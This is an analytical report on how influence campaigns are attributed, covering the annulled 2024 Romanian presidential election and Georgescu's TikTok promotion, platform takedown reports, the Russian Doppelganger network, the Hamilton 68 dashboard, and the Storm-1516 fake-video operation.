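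The second stream of money went through FameUp, a platform that matches influencers with paying clients. Influencers received a brief, and some deliberately omitted the label that the law requires on paid advertising. Many of the videos praised the qualities of a good president without mentioning Georgescu, under tags such as one meaning "balance and uprightness". The SRI counted these videos as indirect promotion because the tags had become associated with him.

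A South African company, FA Agency, also emailed Romanian influencers and offered €1,000 for sharing a clip. One of the owners of the firms where Peșchir had worked was a South African citizen. These foreign links alone do not establish who was behind the promotion.

### How Russia came into it

Russia appears in the SRI's first note only in connection with a network of Sputnik-affiliated accounts that TikTok had found targeting users in Romania and Moldova. The agency did not report that these accounts had promoted Georgescu.

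The most important comparison came from the Interior Ministry, which wrote that the influencer campaign followed the same pattern as one Russia had run in Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. *It's official*, published by Veridica, a Romanian site that analyses disinformation, makes the reasoning explicit: the files do not name the state that backed Georgescu, but its actions are similar to earlier Russian operations. This similarity can be a good lead, but ordinary marketing agencies also ask influencers to post vague, positive messages with a shared hashtag.

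The cyberattacks are a separate strand, as the hacking of the Democrats was in 2016. Whoever probed the electoral authority's servers may have had no connection to whoever paid TikTok users. *Romania targeted by ‘aggressive’ Russian cyber attacks during elections*, a news article from the night the notes came out, takes its headline from the cyber and foreign intelligence material and then turns to TikTok. A reader could miss that the evidence pointing to Russia and the evidence about TikTok came from different documents.

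There were good contextual reasons to suspect Russia. It had a motive, since Georgescu wanted to end aid to Ukraine, and it had recently interfered elsewhere in the region. But the published notes contain no payment, instruction or account record that connects the Russian state to the TikTok campaign.

### What the judges relied on

The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), the ruling itself, fills ten pages. The words "Russia" and "TikTok" do not appear in it, and it refers to Georgescu only as "one of the candidates". The judges wrote that the intelligence notes had become public and that the court had taken note of their contents. They then relied on these facts:

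- Voters saw advertising for one candidate that lacked the marks the electoral law requires.
- That candidate benefited from aggressive promotion that exploited social media algorithms, and from preferential treatment by the platforms.
- His exposure reduced that of his rivals "in direct proportion".
- He reported a campaign budget of zero, which the SRI and Interior Ministry notes contradicted, and which the judges found implausible because everyone knows that campaigns cost money.

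The judges came closest to addressing foreign involvement in a general passage on the right to accurate information, where they wrote that interference by "state or non-state entities" in electoral propaganda must be ruled out. They did not find that any such entity had interfered.

The judges were also inconsistent about who had done what. In one paragraph they wrote that the candidate "benefited" from promotion, which leaves open whether he organised it. Two paragraphs later they wrote that he "manipulated digital technologies". This attributes the manipulation to Georgescu himself, and the judges gave no evidence for it beyond the notes. OSW's *Romania* (2024), an analysis by a Warsaw research institute, reported it as a finding that Georgescu had engaged in manipulation. The judges also referred several times to the use of artificial intelligence, although the SRI's note on TikTok does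 not mention it.

The ruling states no standard of proof. Most of it is written as established fact, but the judges wrote that the campaign finance breach had raised "suspicions" about the fairness of the election, and that one purpose of the annulment was to remove suspicions. They heard no witnesses and did not ask Georgescu for a reply. They noted that the competent authorities have the power to verify, establish and punish such practices, but those authorities had not yet had time to do so.

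The finding about the zero budget is the strongest, because it compares the declaration of no spending with a payment that TikTok had confirmed. But whether Peșchir's money counts as Georgescu's spending depends on what Georgescu knew or agreed to, which the judges did not discuss. The claim about direct proportion is the weakest, since nobody had published measurements of what the other candidates lost.

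Commentators often misdescribe the ruling. *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025), a journal article on whether the court overreached, calls it a response to revelations of "large-scale foreign disinformation". The judges did not adopt the word "foreign", though the phrase is a fair account of the atmosphere. Dobrescu (2025), in an English summary in *Annulment of the electoral process*, writes that the court found "vote rigging" had seriously affected the election, but the Romanian text refers to manipulating voters. Nobody had shown that the count was wrong, and the same judges had confirmed it after a recount.

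### When a court may cancel a vote

The most obvious criticism concerned the dates. *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024), published on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog the day after the ruling, calls the decision extreme and points out that the court had declined to annul the first round only four days earlier. The notes became public in between, which would be the court's answer, but the defence council had met on 28 November, so the state already had the information when the judges confirmed the result.

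The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, issued its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* in January 2025. It recommends that the highest electoral body decide whether to cancel results, subject to review by the highest court. A constitutional court should be able to cancel results on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances clearly regulated by law. Cancellation should be a last resort where irregularities may have affected the outcome, and the parties need a chance to present their views and evidence.

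Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025) reports that the commission advises courts not to base a decision to annul an election solely on classified information, and to state the violations and evidence clearly. The Romanian ruling partly follows this advice. Iohannis had declassified the notes, so anyone could read what the judges read. But the public could not see the underlying data, such as the list of 25,000 accounts, and as far as the ruling shows, neither could the judges.

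The commission did not apply its principles to the Romanian case. The Council of Europe's press release, *Conditions and legal standards* (2025), explains that the question was a general one and that the commission would not examine the facts of the case or the court's decision. The headline of *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights organisation APADOR-CH, states that the annulment violated several democratic standards. That is the organisation's own conclusion, and it is reasonable on Georgescu's right to reply and on the court's power to act unprompted, which the judges derived from a broad reading of their duty to oversee the election.

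The European Court of Human Rights did not rule on the evidence either. It declared Georgescu's application inadmissible because the Convention's right to free elections covers the choice of a legislature, and the Romanian president is not part of one. The court therefore did not consider his complaint that the accusations lacked substance.

### The party behind the hashtag

Within weeks, new reporting cast doubt on the Interior Ministry's comparison with Russia. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for the "balance and uprightness" campaign to the National Liberal Party (PNL), which was in the governing coalition and had its own candidate in the race. The party had hired a communications agency, which had used FameUp. The PNL acknowledged commissioning a campaign but denied that it had meant to help Georgescu.

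EDMO's slides treat the episode as a misuse of public money, since Romanian parties receive state subsidies. According to the slides, TikTok denied allowing paid political content but confirmed that it had processed paid invoices during the election period.

The campaign that the PNL paid for could have come to benefit Georgescu in at least two ways. His supporters may have taken it over by writing his name in the comments under videos that left the ideal president unnamed, or someone in the chain of contractors may have steered it towards him. The first explanation requires no foreign help. The campaign had looked Russian because its paid messages named no candidate, but the client turned out to be Romanian, so neither explanation supports the ministry's original inference.

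VIGINUM, a French agency, studied the Romanian campaign to find out whether the same thing could happen in France. Its report, published in February 2025, describes two techniques that worked together. Coordinated accounts flooded comment sections with the same names and tags until TikTok's recommendation system treated them as a popular subject. Influencers, some of them unaware of the campaign they were serving, supplied the videos under which those comments appeared. VIGINUM relied on what the Romanian authorities had published about a foreign state's involvement, so its report is not a second, independent attribution to Russia.

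### Prosecutors, Brussels and Washington

Romanian prosecutors had the powers the judges lacked. Early in 2025 they placed Georgescu under investigation, partly over his campaign finances, and detained Peșchir on suspicion of electoral bribery. The electoral bureau then barred Georgescu from the repeat election. In September 2025 prosecutors announced charges against him and others in a separate case over an alleged attempt to overthrow the constitutional order. The prosecutor general also described a wider Russian disinformation effort against Romania involving firms with Russian links.

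The alleged coup is weak evidence about the TikTok campaign because it concerns what Georgescu and a mercenary leader, Horațiu Potra, supposedly planned after the court had annulled the vote. Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026) still described Georgescu in April 2026 as under investigation for complicity. The prosecutor general's statement about Russian firms is more relevant, but it is an official allegation about a broad effort and does not prove who ran the accounts that the SRI had counted.

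The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms. It is examining whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risks to elections from manipulation of its recommendation system and from paid political content. A finding against TikTok would establish a failure by the company without identifying the people who exploited it.

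One important piece of evidence from the proceedings became public in February 2026, when the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the EU of censorship. According to the report, TikTok had told the Commission that it had neither found nor received any evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. The Republicans argued that this removed the basis for the annulment.

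TikTok has an interest in that answer, because missing a network of that size while under investigation would be embarrassing. Outsiders also cannot check its logs. But TikTok is the only body known to hold the complete records, and the SRI has never published a list of accounts that would prove it wrong. The Republicans' conclusion goes too far in one respect, because the judges did not mention the 25,000 accounts, and the missing labels and zero budget do not depend on them. The objection still seriously weakens the claim that a huge hidden network carried Georgescu to victory.

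| Claim of December 2024 | What came later | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters coordinated their posts through Telegram | TikTok's counts and DFRLab's investigation agree | Stands, on a modest scale |
| Undeclared money paid for promotion | TikTok confirmed $381,000 from Peșchir | Stands; Georgescu's knowledge is unproven |
| 25,000 accounts formed one network | TikTok told the Commission it had found no evidence | Unproven |
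| The influencer campaign followed a Russian model | The tax authority traced the payment to the PNL | Changed: the client was Romanian |
| Russia ran or paid for the TikTok campaign | Prosecutors and the president allege wider Russian activity | Unproven in public |
| The campaign produced the first-round result | Nobody has published a test of this | Unproven |

### The effect on the vote

Most agencies avoid confident claims about effect, but the SRI wrote that the coordinated campaign had determined Georgescu's rise and ensured his victory. It cited polls that put him below 1% at the start of November, 6.2% in mid-November and 10.6% on 20–21 November. The increase coincided with the activity on TikTok, but a popular candidate also attracts more posts, so the videos could have followed the support as well as caused it. The last poll put him at less than half his actual result, which suggests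 that pollsters were missing some of his voters and may have been missing them earlier too.

The Romanian presidency still uses the same argument. *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026) reports its statement that the court had no need to measure the effect "sociologically" and that a serious distortion of the process was enough. That position is legally defensible and close to the Venice Commission's test of whether irregularities may have affected the outcome. The presidency added that the effect was evident anyway, because a candidate on 3% two weeks before the vote had won 23%, but the timing of that rise alone does not show that the campaign caused it.

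### Two years without the official report

Nicușor Dan, a pro-European independent, won the repeat election in May 2025 against George Simion, the leader of the nationalist party AUR. Dan had promised a detailed report on why the court annulled the first election. According to Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election*, he had still not delivered it nearly two years after the ruling.

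*Romanian nationalists claim they have 'proof of a coup'* describes a report that Dan gave to EU leaders in 2025, which outlined alleged Russian manipulation in favour of one candidate. AUR dismissed it in a 47-page paper, and Moscow denied meddling. *Surpriză de la Nicușor Dan* (Popescu and Vochin, 2026) reports that Dan's office told journalists in August 2026 that the public report would now cover two decades of Russian hybrid operations against Romania and Europe. That history may give useful context, but it will not show who paid for a TikTok video in November 2024.

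Marin (2026), in *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*, reported in October that prosecutors had opened a criminal case in July, after 600 complaints about the annulment. The case concerns the events themselves and so far names no suspect. On 23 November 2026 AUR presented a 436-page document by Laura Gherasim, one of its deputies, disputing the ruling's legality. Rachieru (2026), in *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*, lists the intelligence services, the defence council and the European Commission among the institutions the document examines. Gherasim chairs a parliamentary committee on abuses and corruption, but the document belongs to her party, which has an obvious stake in its conclusions.

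The presidency's reply the next day was the most candid official account of the evidence so far. The presidency acknowledged that the court's evidence had been incomplete because there had been no time to verify it thoroughly. It said that later checks had confirmed the evidence, but it did not publish them. Pușcaș (2026) reports in *Administrația Prezidențială răspunde raportului AUR privind anularea alegerilor din 2024* that the presidency also conceded that electoral law had gaps in protecting the right to a defence, and that the ruling did not rest on foreign interference.

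Dan repeated the last point himself on 27 November, saying that the court had annulled the election over opaque financing and promotion and the abuse of social networks, not over Russian influence (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). A few hours later he clarified that the decision did not rest "directly" on Russian interference, which did not mean that there had been no attempts (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări”*). Both statements fit the text of the ruling. The first surprised people mainly because politicians and journalists had said otherwise for two years.

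On 3 December 2026 Dan said that the coming report would set out connections between Georgescu and Russia (Ionescu and Dinu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*). These connections could matter a great deal for judging the candidate, but to attribute the TikTok campaign, the report would have to link them to the accounts, for instance through a payment to Peșchir, a contract with one of the agencies, or instructions to the people who ran the Telegram channel.

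## Takedown reports and the Doppelganger network

TikTok could dispute the Romanian intelligence service's count of accounts in 2024 because it held the log-in records and the agency had published none. Platforms use such records to write takedown reports, in which they describe the networks they removed and state whom they hold responsible. Outsiders can rarely check these reports, but Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that copied the websites of European newspapers, is an exception. Meta named a Moscow company as one of the campaign's operators in 2022, and journalists later obtained thousands of the company's internal files.

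### What the logs contain

A platform has records of the internet addresses and devices used to log in to an account, and of the email address or phone number used to register it. It also has records of who administers a page, which card paid for an advertisement, and often what users posted and later deleted. Investigators can see these records only if the company hands them over or a court orders it to, as in the American investigations of interference in the 2016 election.

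Investigators usually start with a few suspicious accounts, often after a tip. In July 2018 the security firm FireEye alerted Facebook to a group of pages run from Iran, and Facebook's staff followed that lead to more accounts. Investigators look for whatever the first accounts share with others, such as a phone, a payment card or an administrator, and each new account gives them further links to follow. Deciding which linked accounts belong to the network is harder, because members of a family share an address and a marketing agency may run a hundred clients' pages from one office. But if twenty accounts use the same two phones while claiming to belong to people in twenty different towns, an innocent explanation is unlikely.

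In *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*, Pegum (2024) sets out three tests for what TikTok calls a covert influence operation. The accounts must coordinate, for example by sharing devices or an operator; mislead users or TikTok's systems, for example about where they are; and be trying to manipulate public debate. TikTok allows people to campaign together openly, however repetitive their posts, because they are not deceiving anyone. Some of the evidence comes from outside the platform. In September 2024, TikTok removed 42 accounts aimed at German politics after finding that they coordinated through a separate messaging service.

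Pegum adds that fake activity visible to outsiders is usually not part of a covert network, because skilled operators hide the links between their accounts. This is plausible, but it also suits TikTok, since it implies that only TikTok can tell which accounts belong to a network.

Operators can make the logs less useful. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network that used proxy addresses and clean devices to minimize the infrastructure its accounts shared. It also describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they had aged. If a campaign bought some of those accounts, their creation records would lead to Pakistan no matter who ran the campaign.

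Fake engagement is cheap to buy. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) spent €252 on fake engagement for their own posts and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered it. The sellers took cryptocurrency, and the researchers could reliably trace only four of ten payments from end to end. A platform would see the fake likes without knowing who had paid for them.

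### How far the wording goes

Stamos (2018), then Facebook's chief security officer, explained the company's attribution rules in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* He distinguished finding the people with "primary operational responsibility" from tying them to a real-world sponsor. He also listed four methods of attribution and set limits on how Facebook would use them.

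- Political motive: Facebook would not comment publicly on a state's motives, because it lacked the sources to judge them.
- Coordination between groups: this counts for more when they share a secret, such as stolen data that nobody has published, than when they interact in public.
- Methods: a resemblance to earlier operations is worth reporting but is not enough on its own, because others can copy published techniques.
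- Technical traces: Facebook would name a culprit when it had high confidence in these.

The rules were tested immediately, on 31 July 2018, when Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts without saying who was behind them. A known account of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the St Petersburg company behind the 2016 posts, had administered one of the pages, and some of the methods matched. Stamos judged this insufficient to attribute the accounts to the IRA because real political groups had also interacted with its content. Facebook gave its technical findings to American law enforcement, which it said had "much more information than we do".

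Stamos also noted that Facebook does not need to know who runs a deceptive network before removing it. A platform therefore has less reason than a prosecutor to identify those responsible. Chad Greene, then Facebook's director of security, added in a companion post that the company sometimes acts early because an event is approaching, as it did with the 32 pages. Elections create the same time pressure, so the removals that matter most to voters may come before investigators have identified who was responsible.

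Each platform uses its own vocabulary in current takedown reports. TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2024) defines "operated from" as a geographic location and warns that the company may be unable to name the entities, individuals or groups involved. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) uses "linked to" a country without defining the link, and 78 of its 158 entries name no country. Meta uses the widest range of phrases.

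| Wording | Example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | Google on channels critical of the South Korean government | A coordinated network | Where it was and who ran it |
| "Operated from" | TikTok on a network in Taiwan promoting pro-China narratives | The operators' location | Whether anyone in China was involved |
| "Linked to" a country | Google on channels "linked to Russia" | Some connection to the country | Whether it is a state, a company or private citizens |
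| "Originating in", with "links to individuals in" | Meta on a network in Russia aimed at Hungary | People in that country took part | Their employer and any sponsor |
| "Individuals associated with" an organisation | Meta in November 2022, on the US military | Some of the people had ties to the organisation | Whether it had ordered the work |
| A named company | Meta on the Social Design Agency | The operator | Who paid the company |
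| "Likely working on behalf of" | Meta on freelancers working for Russian individuals | A probable client | The client's identity and any state role |

Google's phrase "linked to Russia" does not necessarily mean that the Kremlin ran a network. In May 2026 Google terminated 157 YouTube channels "linked to the United States" that supported one American party and criticised another, and the wording does not imply that the American government ran them. Networks that target their own country are common. *Russia focused on US, Ukraine, Africa with coordinated tactics* (Peterson, 2022) reports that, by a tally published in December 2022, about two-thirds of the more than 200 networks Meta had removed since 2017 focused on domestic audiences.

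The operators' location can also point to the wrong country. Meta describes a 2026 network that originated in France and Spain and targeted audiences in France and Africa. Its Facebook pages had about 184,200 followers, and it spent roughly $21,400 on advertising. Meta's investigators linked the network to freelancers who were probably working for Russian individuals who wanted to hide its origin. The currency used to pay for advertisements can also be misleading. Another network, which Meta traced to Russia, paid mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

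Google sometimes attributes a campaign to an operator it does not name. In the first half of 2026 it terminated 2,575 YouTube channels that it linked to "a Russian consulting firm", according to the monthly figures in its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) and its second-quarter bulletin. Google evidently believes it knows the operator, but without the firm's name the public cannot compare its finding with anyone else's.

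### From cloned newspapers to two Russian companies

According to Thomas (2024), in *Russian influence operation Doppelganger linked to fringe advertising company*, the German outlets T-Online and Süddeutsche Zeitung were the first to report on Doppelganger, in the summer of 2022. The operators registered web addresses that differed slightly from those of real newspapers, such as spiegel.ltd in place of spiegel.de. They copied the newspapers' designs and added invented articles that argued against sanctions on Russia or against support for Ukraine. Fake accounts and paid advertisements sent readers to the copies. In later versions, the links passed through a chain of other sites and opened the article only for visitors from the target country, which made the campaign harder for investigators abroad to see.

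In September 2022 EU DisinfoLab named the campaign Doppelganger and pointed to actors based in Russia, but did not name a company. That same month Meta announced that it had removed a network that originated in Russia. In December Meta attributed the network to Structura National Technologies, an IT company, and the Social Design Agency (SDA), an IT and public relations firm. Meta did not publish the log-in or payment records behind this finding, so outsiders had to trust it on the link to the two companies, the last and most important step in the attribution.

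VIGINUM then published its own investigation of the campaign in June 2023, and the EU sanctioned both companies the next month. EU judges require such a listing to have a sufficiently solid factual basis, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The US Treasury sanctioned the companies in March 2024, along with their heads, Ilya Gambashidze of the SDA and Nikolai Tupikin of Structura. It said they had acted for the Russian Presidential Administration, President Vladimir Putin's executive office.

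On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department announced the seizure of 32 internet domains used in the campaign and released an FBI agent's affidavit supporting the seizure. The affidavit named a third organisation, ANO Dialog, and alleged that all three had worked under the direction of the Presidential Administration, in particular Sergei Kiriyenko, its first deputy chief of staff. Its evidence included the SDA's project proposals and Gambashidze's notes from meetings with officials. One proposal aimed to help a particular party's candidate win the 2024 US presidential election.

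Meta had not published this kind of evidence and may never have had it. Platform logs can show that two accounts share a phone, but they don't record a planning meeting in Moscow. The affidavit was still an accusation, however, and no trial has tested its contents.

### What the leaked files confirmed

Less than two weeks later, several newsrooms began publishing stories based on leaked SDA files. Detector Media's *What methods does the sanctioned Russian organization ASD use* lists them as Süddeutsche Zeitung, the German broadcasters NDR and WDR, and the Estonian outlet Delfi. The leak supported Meta's identification of the SDA as an operator, which Meta had made almost two years earlier from its own data. The leak is less direct evidence about Structura, because the files came from the SDA. The leak and the affidavit may not be independent of each other, since both rest on the SDA's internal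 papers and may draw on some of the same documents.

The files also showed that Meta's label covered only part of the company's business. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) assesses the company's capabilities using more than 3,000 of the documents. According to *Weapons of Mass Confusion*, onepercentrule's summary of that work, Meta and EU institutions mistook Doppelganger for a stand-alone operation when it was one business line of a larger, Kremlin-funded contractor. That criticism is partly fair, but Meta had identified the right company, and a platform naturally defines an operation by the activity it can see.

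Later leaks revealed more of the company's work. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* connects the SDA to a fake news video about a luxury flat that the Ukrainian president had supposedly bought for his mother. VSquare, an investigative outlet that covers Central Europe, reports on files that link the SDA and the Presidential Administration to a provocation for which a Serbian court convicted three men. The verdicts blamed Russian intelligence structures. If both the files and the verdicts are right, more than one part of the Russian state was involved, and attributing the provocation only to the SDA would hide that.

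The company's own figures need more caution. According to the leaked files, its "Russian digital army" of fake accounts wrote 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. A contractor reporting to its client has good reason to exaggerate its output, and the figure does not show how many people read the comments or how many the platforms deleted within minutes.

The audience Meta could measure was much smaller. The network it removed in 2022 had spent around $105,000 on advertisements, but its 703 Facebook pages had about 4,000 followers in total, an average of fewer than six each. An SDA network that Meta described in 2026 had about 1,300 followers. Follower counts understate the audience because they miss people who saw an advertisement or a comment without following anything, but they don't support the SDA's account of its own success. The political scientist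 Thomas Rid, who examined the files for *Foreign Affairs* in 2024, concluded that the SDA exaggerated its success and that anxious Western coverage had given it its biggest boost. If he is right, exposing an operation also gives its operator coverage to show the client.

The files also allowed outsiders to check Meta's enforcement. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) combined them with research on Meta's advertising. According to Check First, the Finnish group that published the study with two partners, the SDA ran more than 8,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms and continued to advertise after it came under sanctions. Meta maintains that its systems catch Doppelganger's advertisements quickly, typically before anyone sees them. Both statements could be true if the network attempted far more than 8,000 advertisements, but Meta still accepted the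 SDA's payments after naming the company in 2022.

### The operators after exposure

Doppelganger has continued despite all of this. Meta saw the network's activity stop suddenly in late January 2026 and resume in March, with Hungary as a new target before an election there. The advertisements attacked the opposition Tisza party. By May the operators had returned to targeting France and Germany.

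Meta also attributes new networks to ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019. One promoted the Strong Armenia party before Armenia's parliamentary election of June 2026, and had about 9,600 followers on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram. Meta connects ANO Dialog to Doppelganger by citing the Justice Department's affidavit, similar techniques for redirecting links, and a contractor that had worked for both. The shared contractor is the strongest of this evidence, but Meta doesn't name it. Meta's use of the affidavit shows that platforms also use governments' attributions.

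Platforms also revise their attributions. In its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), Meta changed its attribution of a long-running Iranian operation, which it now assigns to the group researchers call Endless Mayfly. Revisions like this are a good sign, and few governments publish them.

### Hamilton 68 and the cost of a secret list

In August 2017, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the Washington think tank the German Marshall Fund, launched a public website called Hamilton 68. It displayed the hashtags, topics and links that were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts connected with Russian influence activities. Reporters and politicians often cited it as a tracker of Russian bots.

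According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet*, the team behind the Hamilton 68 dashboard began with networks that engaged with content from Russian state media and influence operations, and an algorithm picked the most influential accounts. Nobody checked every account individually. The list could include anyone who amplified Russian material "wittingly or unwittingly", so it mixed bots and trolls with sincere Americans. The team explained this at the time and published the German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* to correct misreadings. It did not publish the list of accounts, to protect their owners from harassment.

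Twitter could identify the accounts but kept its findings private for five years. Internal emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in January 2023, after Elon Musk had given reporters access to the company's files, show that staff had examined the list. Only 36 of the 644 accounts, fewer than 6%, were registered in Russia, the Daily Dot reported. Yoel Roth, who later became head of trust and safety, wrote that the site "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). Roth proposed an ultimatum that Twitter would release the list if the alliance did not, but according to The Twitter Files, colleagues worried about confronting a politically connected group.

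An account registered outside Russia could still be Russian-run, because the IRA's staff used American servers to hide their location. Even so, Roth's review is strong evidence against the popular belief that the site's accounts were Russian, and the alliance accepts that many of them were genuine. Taibbi explains in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68* that his case also relied on interviews with people on the list. The emails do not fully support his charge of media fraud, since the published method had disclosed that real users were included. But the site claimed to track Russian influence operations, so its operators should have expected readers to assume its accounts were Russian.

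The two sides also disagree about #ReleaseTheMemo, a hashtag that Republicans used in January 2018 to demand publication of a memo about FBI surveillance. Roth reviewed accounts that had posted it and found no Russian connection. The alliance answers that data Twitter released a year later contained more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts Twitter had attributed to foreign operations, including the IRA. Both findings can be true because a foreign operator can join a hashtag that Americans started. The alliance's own analysts thought at the time that Russian-linked accounts made up a "very, very small percentage" of the activity.

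Hamilton 68 closed in December 2018. Its successor follows only official and openly state-backed accounts, which need no attribution. The original dashboard measured which accounts repeated Russian material, but people who believe that material repeat it too, so the dashboard could not show even whether the accounts formed one coordinated network. Because the list was secret, nobody outside Twitter could correct the mistake.

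### Testing whether states worked together

Twitter let outsiders check some of its attributions. From 2018 it released archives of posts from accounts it had removed and attributed to state-backed operations. Using these archives, Wang and colleagues reported that thirteen states had interacted intentionally and strategically, separately from their domestic campaigns. If so, an attribution that names one government might also need to name a partner.

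Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, using 26 campaigns attributed to 16 countries, with about 17,400 accounts. Unlike the earlier study, theirs included a control group of roughly 296,000 users who had posted about the same subjects over the same periods. If two campaigns both discuss Syria, their accounts will share hashtags and links without any agreement between governments, and so will ordinary people who discuss Syria.

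The researchers looked for two kinds of coordination. For similarity, they compared accounts on shared retweets, links and hashtags, on similar wording, and on retweets made within ten seconds of the original post. For direct contact, they measured how often an account in one campaign retweeted or replied to accounts in the other, with a score that multiplies two fractions:

suspiciousness = (contacts with the other campaign ÷ all the account's contacts) × (contacts with the other campaign ÷ all the other campaign's posts)

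An account that makes 10 retweets, 5 of them from a campaign with 50 posts, scores 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. An account that makes 1,000 retweets, 5 of them from a campaign with 5,000 posts, scores 0.005 × 0.001, which is ten thousand times lower. The score is meant to separate deliberate interest in a small campaign from the accidental retweets of a busy account.

They then ran 197 tests, one for each pair of countries and kind of behaviour, to see whether the campaign accounts had higher scores than the control users. None of the results was statistically significant. Qatar paired with Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked most suspicious in the combined data, but its p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, meaning that differences at least that large would turn up by chance almost half the time. The lowest p-value reported for any pair was 0.39, for Armenia and Russia,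 far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

This undermines the earlier claim, though it doesn't prove that the states never cooperated. The campaign attributed to Bangladesh had only 11 accounts, too few to reveal any but a very strong pattern. The researchers had control data for only some of the known operations, and they acknowledge that choosing control users by hashtag can make the comparison too broad or too narrow. Governments could also agree on a message or hire the same contractor without their accounts ever interacting. The researchers relied on Twitter's attributions, so any mistakes in them would affect the results.

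### What the platforms still publish in 2026

Pantè and colleagues linked to a saved copy of Twitter's archive page from August 2024. X, formerly Twitter, has become the least open of the large platforms about covert operations. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that it released no transparency or enforcement updates during their experiment from September to November 2025.

| Platform | What it publishes | What outsiders cannot check |
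|---|---|---|
| Meta | Two reports a year, with case descriptions, follower counts, advertising spending, some named operators and a public list of technical indicators | Log-in and payment records, most of the removed posts |
| Google | Quarterly bulletins, with a sentence or two on each campaign's language and politics | Channel names, the evidence, the meaning of "linked to" |
| TikTok | Regular updates with location, audience, and numbers of accounts and followers | Account names, the technical evidence |
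| X | No updates in the period the NATO-affiliated researchers examined | Nearly everything |

Meta used to report every quarter, but it published no scheduled report in the second half of 2025 until December, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) confirms the move to half-yearly publication. The report labelled as the second half of 2026 mostly covers the first half. An inquiry that opens just after an election could wait months for Meta's account of the vote. TikTok has moved towards more frequent reporting. It started a separate report on covert operations in May 2024, and Greer (2025), in *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report*, referred to monthly disclosures.

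A platform that publishes more about its takedowns does not necessarily catch more fake accounts. Five weeks after Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake engagement, X had removed 82% of the accounts they identified and TikTok only 4%. Those accounts came from commercial sellers and promoted harmless posts, so the result is weak evidence about skilled political operators. It does suggest that a thorough takedown report is as poor a guide as a short one to how much a platform has missed.

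Researchers have also lost tools for finding networks themselves. In 2023, Twitter ended the free data access that had allowed academics to collect millions of posts. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which showed how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, and it offers approved researchers a replacement with tighter conditions. EU law now entitles vetted researchers to some platform data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

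Without bulk data, outsiders depend more on what a platform chooses to display. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) tied a network of accounts to China using a label for a Chinese Android app and the accounts' peak activity during Chinese office hours. Most of the accounts had little engagement. The label and the hours are reasonable evidence of where the operators were, although an operator who knows about the label can avoid it and a posting schedule is easy to imitate. Neither clue shows who the operators worked for.

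## Storm-1516: how several governments traced fake videos to Russia

Meta named the Social Design Agency after studying accounts on its own services. That approach works less well against Storm-1516, a Russian operation that publishes videos of invented witnesses, because the operation pays people with real accounts and real news sites to spread some of its stories. Between December 2024 and December 2025, four public bodies nevertheless blamed Russians for its work. The US Treasury and the European Union sanctioned individuals, VIGINUM published a technical report, and the German government accused Russia itself.

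### From an invented witness to an American senator

In August 2023 a supposed journalist called Mohammed Al-Alawi claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property in an Egyptian resort. That December a man posing as Al-Alawi's brother claimed that Ukrainian intelligence had murdered the journalist for revealing this. Egyptian newspapers ran the story, probably for money, and Egypt's interior ministry denied it.

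VIGINUM considers this the first Storm-1516 operation. The agency's report, which the SGDSN published in May 2025, covers 77 operations up to 5 March 2025. Of these, 35 attacked Ukraine or its leaders, and the other 42 attacked Western politicians, elections and events, or the Russian opposition in exile. The operations usually followed the same sequence.

**Making the video.** VIGINUM believes that the operators hired amateur actors for more than half of the operations. Fact-checkers found that one actor, who posed as an employee of the jeweller Cartier in New York, was a student who had lived in St Petersburg. From February 2024 the operators also used AI to generate voices and faces. In October 2024 they released a video in which a man appeared to accuse Tim Walz, Kamala Harris's running mate, of abusing him at school. The video impersonated a real former pupil, whose face the operators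 had probably copied from photographs.

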